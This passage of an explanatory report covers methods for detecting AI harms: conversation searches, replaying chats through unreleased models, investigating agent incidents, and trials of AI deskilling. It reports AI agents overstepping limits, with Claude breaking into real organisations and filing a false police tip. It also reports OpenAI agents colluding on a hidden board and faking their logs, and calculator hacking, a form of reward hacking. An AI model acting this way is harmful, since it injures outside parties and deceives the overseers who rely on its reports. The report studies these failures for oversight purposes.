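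Like complaints, mood doesn't reveal harm that the user enjoys. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently acted on false beliefs. Users who had sent messages Claude had written and regretted it gave lower ratings. Searching by mood would therefore tend to find the regretted messages but miss cases where users acted on false beliefs.

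A user's mood is also a poor sign of harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The search found the conversation only because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. In another, ChatGPT polished a plea for a gift card that looked like part of a romance scam. The search found that one only because its model wrongly attributed the distress in the message to the user, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

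Many conversations are also too short for a user's mood to change, so the search misses someone who gets bad advice in the first reply and leaves. In longer conversations, a user may become sadder because the subject is a divorce or an illness, so the judging model has to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the subject.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

All these searches find a problem only after users have encountered it. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, searches for problems before release by replaying old conversations through a new model. Williams and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

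1. Choose a user's message at random from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, and have a grading model count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
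5. After release, make the same counts in real conversations and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of problems. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

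One advantage is that the replayed conversations don't look like tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is therefore more likely to misbehave in a replay than in a conventional test.

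Agents are harder to replay because they may edit files or send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked a model to tell the real runs from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

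### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the replays with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other used the previous model's rate of each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast.

| Forecast | Deployment Simulation | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of change, 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 right (92%) | Challenging Prompts: 7 right (54%) |
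| Direction of change, all 27 comparable cases | 20 right (74%) | Challenging Prompts: 16 right (59%) |
| Rate for GPT-5.4, 9 harmful-content categories | Closer in 6 | Challenging Prompts: closer in 3 |
| Rate for GPT-5.4, all 20 categories | Closer in 11 | Previous rate: closer in 9 |

The 92% is a good result, but it comes from only 13 cases, all about harmful content. Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. Those prompts hadn't produced an extremist reply from any of the models, so they couldn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted all three as wrong. The one clear miss by the replays concerned sexual content in GPT-5.2, where they predicted that the rate would fall by about a third and it rose by about two thirds.

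Restricting the comparison to large changes also favors the replays, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the replays did not predict rates significantly better than assuming nothing would change. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for those, the earlier rate was already a good prediction. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were closer than the earlier rate in eight.

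Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They later improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After looking, they corrected two errors, and the number of categories in which the replays did better than the Challenging Prompts fell from eight of nine to six. The remaining advantage is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and they say it should not count as confirmation.

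Even so, a method that often identifies what will get worse is valuable to a company about to release a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has already used the method to find blind spots in its older tests and to inform release decisions.

### Calculator hacking

The most interesting result of the replays was that GPT-5.1 tended to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI had not included this behavior in any of its lists. It calls the behavior "calculator hacking" and regards it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted.

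Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, using the model's replies to conversations that an earlier model had handled. The audit picked out calculator hacking, so it would have found the problem before any user met it. But OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and the habit was fairly common. They call the result "limited positive evidence" that the audit can find new problems.

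The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had about 700,000 conversations and assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. This gives a detection threshold of about 0.003%, because a behaviour that common would appear about 20 times on average and almost certainly at least ten times. If that assumption holds, the result rules out new kinds of misbehaviour above the threshold. Calculator hacking is the only real case that supports the assumption.

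The replays were much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. The replays had run on different software from the service real users had, a problem OpenAI says it has since fixed. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

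Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new misalignment in these releases, calculator hacking. But ChatGPT also began mentioning goblins unusually often with GPT-5.1, and there is no reason an audit for misconduct would flag a harmless word. Replays would suit a simpler check, because they produce an old and a new reply to the same message. Counting which words had become more common might well have revealed this change before release.

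### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its organisers offered free access to older ChatGPT models, and users agreed to let their anonymised chats be released.

The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three GPT-5 models to forecast how often each would misbehave. On average, these forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a modest difference between two models with much confidence.

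In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in deployment. The conversations were at least a year and a half older than the model. Old conversations can therefore expose a new fault if ordinary requests trigger it.

The method works much less well for faults involving tools and longer tasks, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so WildChat is also a poor place to look for harms that develop over hundreds of messages.

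Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies don't usually publish a model's full written reasoning. A grader who can read the reasoning may see that the model had identified a statement as false. Williams and colleagues found that hiding the reasoning raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

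Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They warn that the judge may have been "marking its own homework". Changing the judge barely altered the ranking, but the replacement was also from OpenAI, so this doesn't rule out a preference that both judges share. A competitor's model would have been a better check.

### Conversations and harms the searches don't cover

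Companies leave a lot of conversations out of these searches. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may well choose a temporary chat, and a hospital that uses ChatGPT will probably have a business account. A fault that mainly affects such users could be common without appearing in the sample.

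Old conversations also can't include uses that don't exist yet. If a new model can manage a bank account, last month's messages will contain few requests for that. Using the most recent conversations helps when usage changes gradually, but not when a new ability changes what people ask for.

Deployment Simulation generates only one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. If a new model is a little more flattering, people may confide in it more, and it may then flatter them more. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But those forecasts were about how often known misbehaviour occurs, and a harmful relationship between a person and a chatbot might depend much more on later turns.

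Replays, like other tests, are too few to reveal very rare failures, and extreme-value forecasting can help only with the ones someone has already named.

Much harm also happens after the chat ends. OpenAI learned about the faulty Excel macro because the user came back and complained. Another user might have restored a backup, or not noticed the missing rows until the end of the year. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound. They also studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a person became more dependent on Claude from one month to the next.

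### Problems the judging model doesn't recognise

All of these methods use a language model to select what staff see. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) argue that language models struggle to spot errors that their instructions don't describe. They built a system that groups conversations by the kind of error they seem to contain, and tested it on error types that weren't in its training data. Its accuracy on these unknown types was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of the methods they compared it with, which included GPT-4o. But when half of the error types were unknown, it correctly identified the unknown ones only 22%, 30% and 62% of the time in three collections of dialogues.

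Newer models are probably better at this, as Sheahan's comparison of judges suggests. But her test measured how well they agreed with human experts, so it can't reveal a problem that both the experts and the models miss. The judge and the chatbot may also share a fault. For example, a judge that has learned to flatter might rate a flattering reply as kind. Companies could reduce this risk by using judges from different developers and having people read some conversations that no model has flagged.

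Several of OpenAI's categories depend on reading the chatbot's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to read or that the models may learn to hide their intentions. Better judgement can't make up for that missing evidence. Searches of agents' action logs have the same problem.

### Privacy and access

People didn't write these conversations for researchers, so their privacy needs protecting, but the measures that do this also make the search less sensitive. Summaries leave out details that might explain a problem, and the minimum group size removes the rarest cases. The protection is also incomplete. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and recovered private details from up to 65% of the chats they targeted. An outside audit for Anthropic failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues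 think the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic took a first step towards opening up its data by running a trial in which three outside groups designed their own studies (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Anthropic searched about 250,000 Claude conversations for each of Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 sessions with its coding tool for METR. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model, so METR could compare use before and after.

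The outside researchers chose the questions and analysed the results. Anthropic ran the searches, paid for them and reviewed every group of results before sharing it. The researchers couldn't open the conversations behind a summary to check whether it was misleading. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that AI companies test public, consented collections of conversations against their private data, so that outsiders know how far to trust the public collections. Newer collections would have to include long conversations and ones where the AI uses tools, which WildChat mostly lacks.

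## Searching agents' records after a first incident

An AI agent that works on a task for hours leaves a transcript of its reasoning, its actions and the responses it received. Companies store far more transcripts than their staff could read, but once they learn that one agent has done something harmful, they can search the other transcripts for the same behavior.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from cybersecurity tests that should have had no connection. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs. They began on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

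In all three incidents, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a piece of secret information hidden on another computer. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests had left a connection open, and Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. This happened in only six runs, about one in 23,500, and in four of them Claude attacked the same company. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would probably not have exposed these incidents.

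Anthropic's earlier checks were also unlikely to catch the six runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. If staff had reviewed a random 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

### The batch that the first search missed

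To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The transcripts included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime broke into an outside organisation's computer.

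Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The search had two stages, according to Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. In the second, Claude reviewed all the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe.

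The recall of such a search is the product of two shares:

recall = share of incidents in the records searched × share of those that the reviewers recognise

The first search covered too few records. It missed the January incident because no reviewer was given the transcript, so a better reviewer would not have found it either. The wider search covered many more records, but it is harder to judge how well it recognised incidents. It found all four known cases, but a search that recognised only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also already knew about these four. A stronger test would be to plant, say, 100 artificial incidents of various kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

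The four incidents involved seven runs, so only about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts belonged to a known break-in. A person reading 500 transcripts a day would have needed 50 years to read all the flagged ones, so Anthropic had to use a model as the reviewer. However, models can misjudge serious cases. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on three of the recorded break-ins and concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the most worrying one.

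The search was also limited by its criteria. The first stage could have missed an agent that damaged a company's internal files without showing any sign of internet access. Finding nothing "of similar or worse severity" does not rule out many less severe incidents.

### Forms sent to real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported some of these. Among other things, Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the break-ins and judged that they had "minimal real-world impact".

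The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

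The 20 visa applications came from a different model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted one in May and the other 19 in August. On the day Anthropic disclosed the incidents, the White House said the company had discovered them in late September, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the police tip in its test logs on 28 September.

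| Incident | Date | Discovered | Time unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | About seven months |
| Earliest of the other three break-ins | April | 24 July | About three months |
| First visa application | May | Late September | Four to five months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Late September | One to two months |

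The police also missed the tip, which their website had marked as spam, until Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Nineteen of the applications date from August, after Anthropic had searched its cybersecurity tests and begun making them safer. The first search was for hacking, and filling in the wrong form doesn't much resemble hacking. The wider search reported in September may have left out these runs, missed them, or rated them as less serious. After finding them, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

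All of these incidents happened in evaluations or internal use, so they don't show how often Claude does such things for customers. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where people aren't telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and extra safeguards are in place. Customers' records would also be harder to search so long afterwards. Anthropic generally keeps the transcripts of its benchmark tests. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), it stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If an incident went unnoticed for seven months, there might have been no transcript of it.

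### What investigators need to know

To explain an incident after it has been found, Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to the working conditions and management decisions behind it. For AI agents, they propose looking for three kinds of cause.

| Kind of cause | Examples | Records that help to identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
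| System factors | Flawed training data or rewards; poor standing instructions; faults in the software that connects the model to its tools | Documentation, logs of changes to the system, logs from each component |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a broken tool, false or malicious information | The user's request, the information the agent received, each tool's version, errors and state |
| Cognitive errors | Overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing badly, carrying out an action incorrectly | The agent's written reasoning, responses and actions |

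A cognitive error is the immediate cause of the harm, and system and contextual factors make it more likely. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only to describe visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that agents think like people. The same records can help investigators identify more than one kind of cause. For instance, an agent's reasoning may reveal a misunderstanding and include text from the misleading web page that led to it.

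The live website and the gap in the instructions were contextual factors in the police tip incident. Claiming to remember a suspect was an error in choosing what to do. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it reported in October to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to reduce persistence, which treats it partly as a system factor. Prohibiting form submissions would probably have prevented the tip, but persistence could still have caused trouble elsewhere.

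Incident databases rarely contain enough information for this kind of analysis. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from the AI Incident Database's editors, in which a self-driving car had two similar accidents, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database might classify both as collisions with the same technical cause, although engineers would need to fix different things. For a full investigation, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs and give investigators secure access to the exact version of the model, so they can reconstruct what happened.

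### Running the model again with different evidence

Anthropic reconstructed parts of three of the break-ins by a method it calls resampling:

1. Choose a point in the transcript shortly before the model did something harmful.
2. Change one thing the model had seen, for example by adding evidence that it was connected to the real internet.
3. Run the model from that point many times, with another model imitating the responses of outside systems if the run continues for several steps.
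4. Have a model judge how often the harmful action occurs, and compare this with runs from the unchanged transcript.

If the change makes the harmful action much rarer, the missing evidence was probably part of the cause. If it makes no difference, investigators have to look for another explanation.

In the most worrying of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model attacked a company's systems and then stopped on its own.

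| Model | What Anthropic changed | Share of reruns in which the model continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | 67% |
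| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | Made the company look fictional | 100% |
| Research model | Inserted into its reasoning that the company was real | 0% |

The changes affected models differently. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof of this made almost no difference. It had assumed it had permission, and evidence against this greatly reduced the attacks. Most of the remaining activity after the notice was reading pages or data.

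The added signs of reality did change what Mythos 5 wrote. In about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, it acknowledged just before committing to its plan that the target might be real. But it continued just as often, so its apparent belief in a simulation can't be the whole reason for what it did. It did respond to an unmistakable statement that the system was real, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

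Mythos 5 also tended to continue whatever it had started. A reminder to stay within the task made it stop in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but the model stopped in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after the reminder.

These experiments have weaknesses. The reruns start from a record that already includes hours of questionable behaviour, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern. The imitated responses aren't quite like real ones. Anthropic also used models to classify most of the results and couldn't check them all by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between two versions of a transcript than in any single percentage, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient would affect both versions.

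### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In its July report, Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, and in its reasoning it described the systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded, with some reservations about Mythos 5, that Claude had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief.

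By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming the models' tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and their willingness to cause harm to complete it. The resampling results, published in September, supported both explanations. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

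Another test showed how much the context had affected Mythos 5's judgement. Anthropic gave separate copies of the model the result of each action without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence as real for only 1% of its actions.

The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after further tests. In July, Anthropic had called it a reason for cautious optimism, since the newest of the three models had behaved best. But when Anthropic reran the model from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, but the original outcome seems to have been lucky. The instructions also mattered. When Anthropic edited them to let the model abandon a broken task without penalty,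 and reran it from shortly after its target went down, it gave up within four turns every time.

Anthropic found no single cause in training for Mythos 5's behaviour. It had trained two versions of the model and released the one without certain exercises that reward accepting failure when a task can't properly be completed, which staff found more usable. To test whether such exercises matter, Anthropic later took a partly trained version and continued training it with a wider range of them. This model's median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, improved from 6 to 2, while the released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point, scored 4. This is better evidence than a comparison between generations of models, which differ in many ways. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

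It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 in some sense knew that its targets were real. Methods for reading the model's internal state produced only weak evidence that it did, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

Anthropic has added simulated versions of these situations to its pre-release tests. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The newer models took these actions only after writing that they thought the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results may not carry over to real systems.

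### What outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. A single agent's transcript might have shown only a few odd messages, so a reader would have had to compare many transcripts to discover the scale of the cooperation. In the four Anthropic break-ins, by contrast, each run involved one agent working alone.

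Agents don't always record their actions truthfully. OpenAI's agents partly faked their activity logs, so a search that relied on those logs could have missed what happened. Investigators can check agents' records against those kept by the other systems involved, such as Hugging Face's.

METR has wider access at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI, where it could examine 18 days of activity. The Anthropic agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR's involvement was useful even before the investigation began, because Anthropic discovered the missing batch while preparing transcripts for METR.

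METR was less impressed by the evidence in Anthropic's wider risk assessment. In October 2026, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, but outsiders can't judge those examples.

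## Measuring harms that produce no incident

An endoscopist looks inside a patient's bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. Suppose she has worked for a few months with an AI system that marks growths on her screen, and has become slightly worse at spotting them without it. Her patients don't know what she missed, she may not have noticed any change, and no log records a fault. Someone would have to compare hundreds of examinations to detect the decline.

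### Comparing like with like

Comparing people who use a system with people who don't can mislead, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 Arizona pupils whose schools offered an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But the pupils who practised more may have been keener, and might have scored higher even without the tutor.

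In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system, so large groups should be alike even in ways nobody has measured. This becomes less certain if people drop out. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI science tutor for British school exams, pupils with the tutor scored 0.33 SD higher than the control group. But 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the tutored group never took the final test. If the missing control pupils were mostly strong ones who preferred to revise alone, the true gain was smaller.

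Researchers also have to decide what the control group gets. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance test, with human tutoring and with no tutoring. AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Without the untutored group, researchers could not have told whether both kinds of tutoring worked or neither did.

A company that has already released a system can keep a *holdout group*, a small random share of users who go without it for months. This works like an A/B test that runs long enough for slow effects to appear. Holding back 1% of a million users gives a group of 10,000, which is still too small to detect changes in many harms that also occur without the system. The comparison is also less reliable if holdout users get something similar elsewhere, as when a student without access to a university's AI tutor uses ChatGPT instead.

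If everyone will get the system eventually, an organisation can introduce it in stages, preferably in random order, and compare places that have it with places still waiting. The comparison ends when the last place gets the system, so slower effects go unmeasured. The analysis can also underestimate harm if it uses places that already have the system as the comparison. Suppose one hospital starts using AI in January and another in July, and doctors' skills decline gradually after each start. An analyst who compares the July hospital with the January one will subtract a decline that AI is still causing. Comparing each hospital only with those that haven't started is safer.

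The simplest design compares the same people before and after deployment. It assumes that nothing else changed, which is often wrong. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after chatbot sessions, but loneliness also fell in the control group. Researchers who had followed only the chatbot users would have overestimated the chatbot's effect.

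*Difference-in-differences* deals with part of this problem by subtracting the change in a comparison group. In this invented example, the figures are the share of examinations in which doctors working without AI found a growth:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals that introduced AI | 28% | 22% | −6 points |
| Hospitals that did not | 27% | 25% | −2 points |

(22 − 28) − (25 − 27) = −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points

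Two of the six points would probably have disappeared anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of four points. The two groups of hospitals don't need to start at the same level, but the analyst must assume they would have changed by the same amount without AI. Similar trends in earlier years make this assumption more believable but can't prove it.

The subtraction also adds uncertainty. If each group of hospitals carried out 800 examinations before and 650 after, the six-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. The four-point estimate has a margin of about 6.4 points, so chance alone could explain it.

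### Polish endoscopists without their AI

The figures for the hospitals that introduced AI resemble those in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a real study of four Polish centres that began using AI to detect growths at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

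They compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News*, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they had thought there might be a small effect but not one this large or consistent.

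*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists other possible explanations for the lower detection rate, including trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the patients. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would tend to lower the rate. But 45% of them were men, up from 38%, and men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The adjustment only grouped patients as under 60 or older, so it may not have removed the whole effect of age. The researchers also had no centres without AI for a difference-in-differences comparison.

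It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Doctors found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight afterwards. The missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous ones, but the study was too small to establish this.

In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have redirected their attention. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might concentrate on getting a complete view of the bowel. That would be reasonable while the AI is working, but dangerous if it fails and doctors haven't kept up their own skill at spotting growths.

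The Polish team replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and warned that lost skill might already be affecting the control groups in randomised trials of these tools. If the same doctors examine patients with and without AI, a decline in their unaided work makes the AI look more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in all those trials had become six percentage points worse at detecting adenomas without AI, about three quarters of the gain would only have made up for lost skill. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomising doctors or whole hospitals instead of patients.

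### A Norwegian study finds no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

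| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The Polish result could still hold, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI and may never have come to rely on it.

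The Norwegian study could have missed a fairly large effect, too. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how the two groups perform without it.

### Two trials of AI in university courses

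The University of Maryland tested an AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 of its students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025, and published the results in October 2026 in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower with the assistant among sections of the same course.

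Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused such a large loss, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If it harmed only those students, their grades must have fallen by an average of 1.9 SD (0.29/0.15) to produce the overall loss of 0.29 SD. That is hard to believe when about 40% of them had just one session. Access might have affected other students if instructors changed how they taught, but with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could also have contributed to the difference.

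A larger trial, published in November, found learning gains. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. Some made tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, and others made simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait one term, then compared each class's results with its own earlier terms.

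| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | 2,379 students, one university | 7,200 students, 19 universities |
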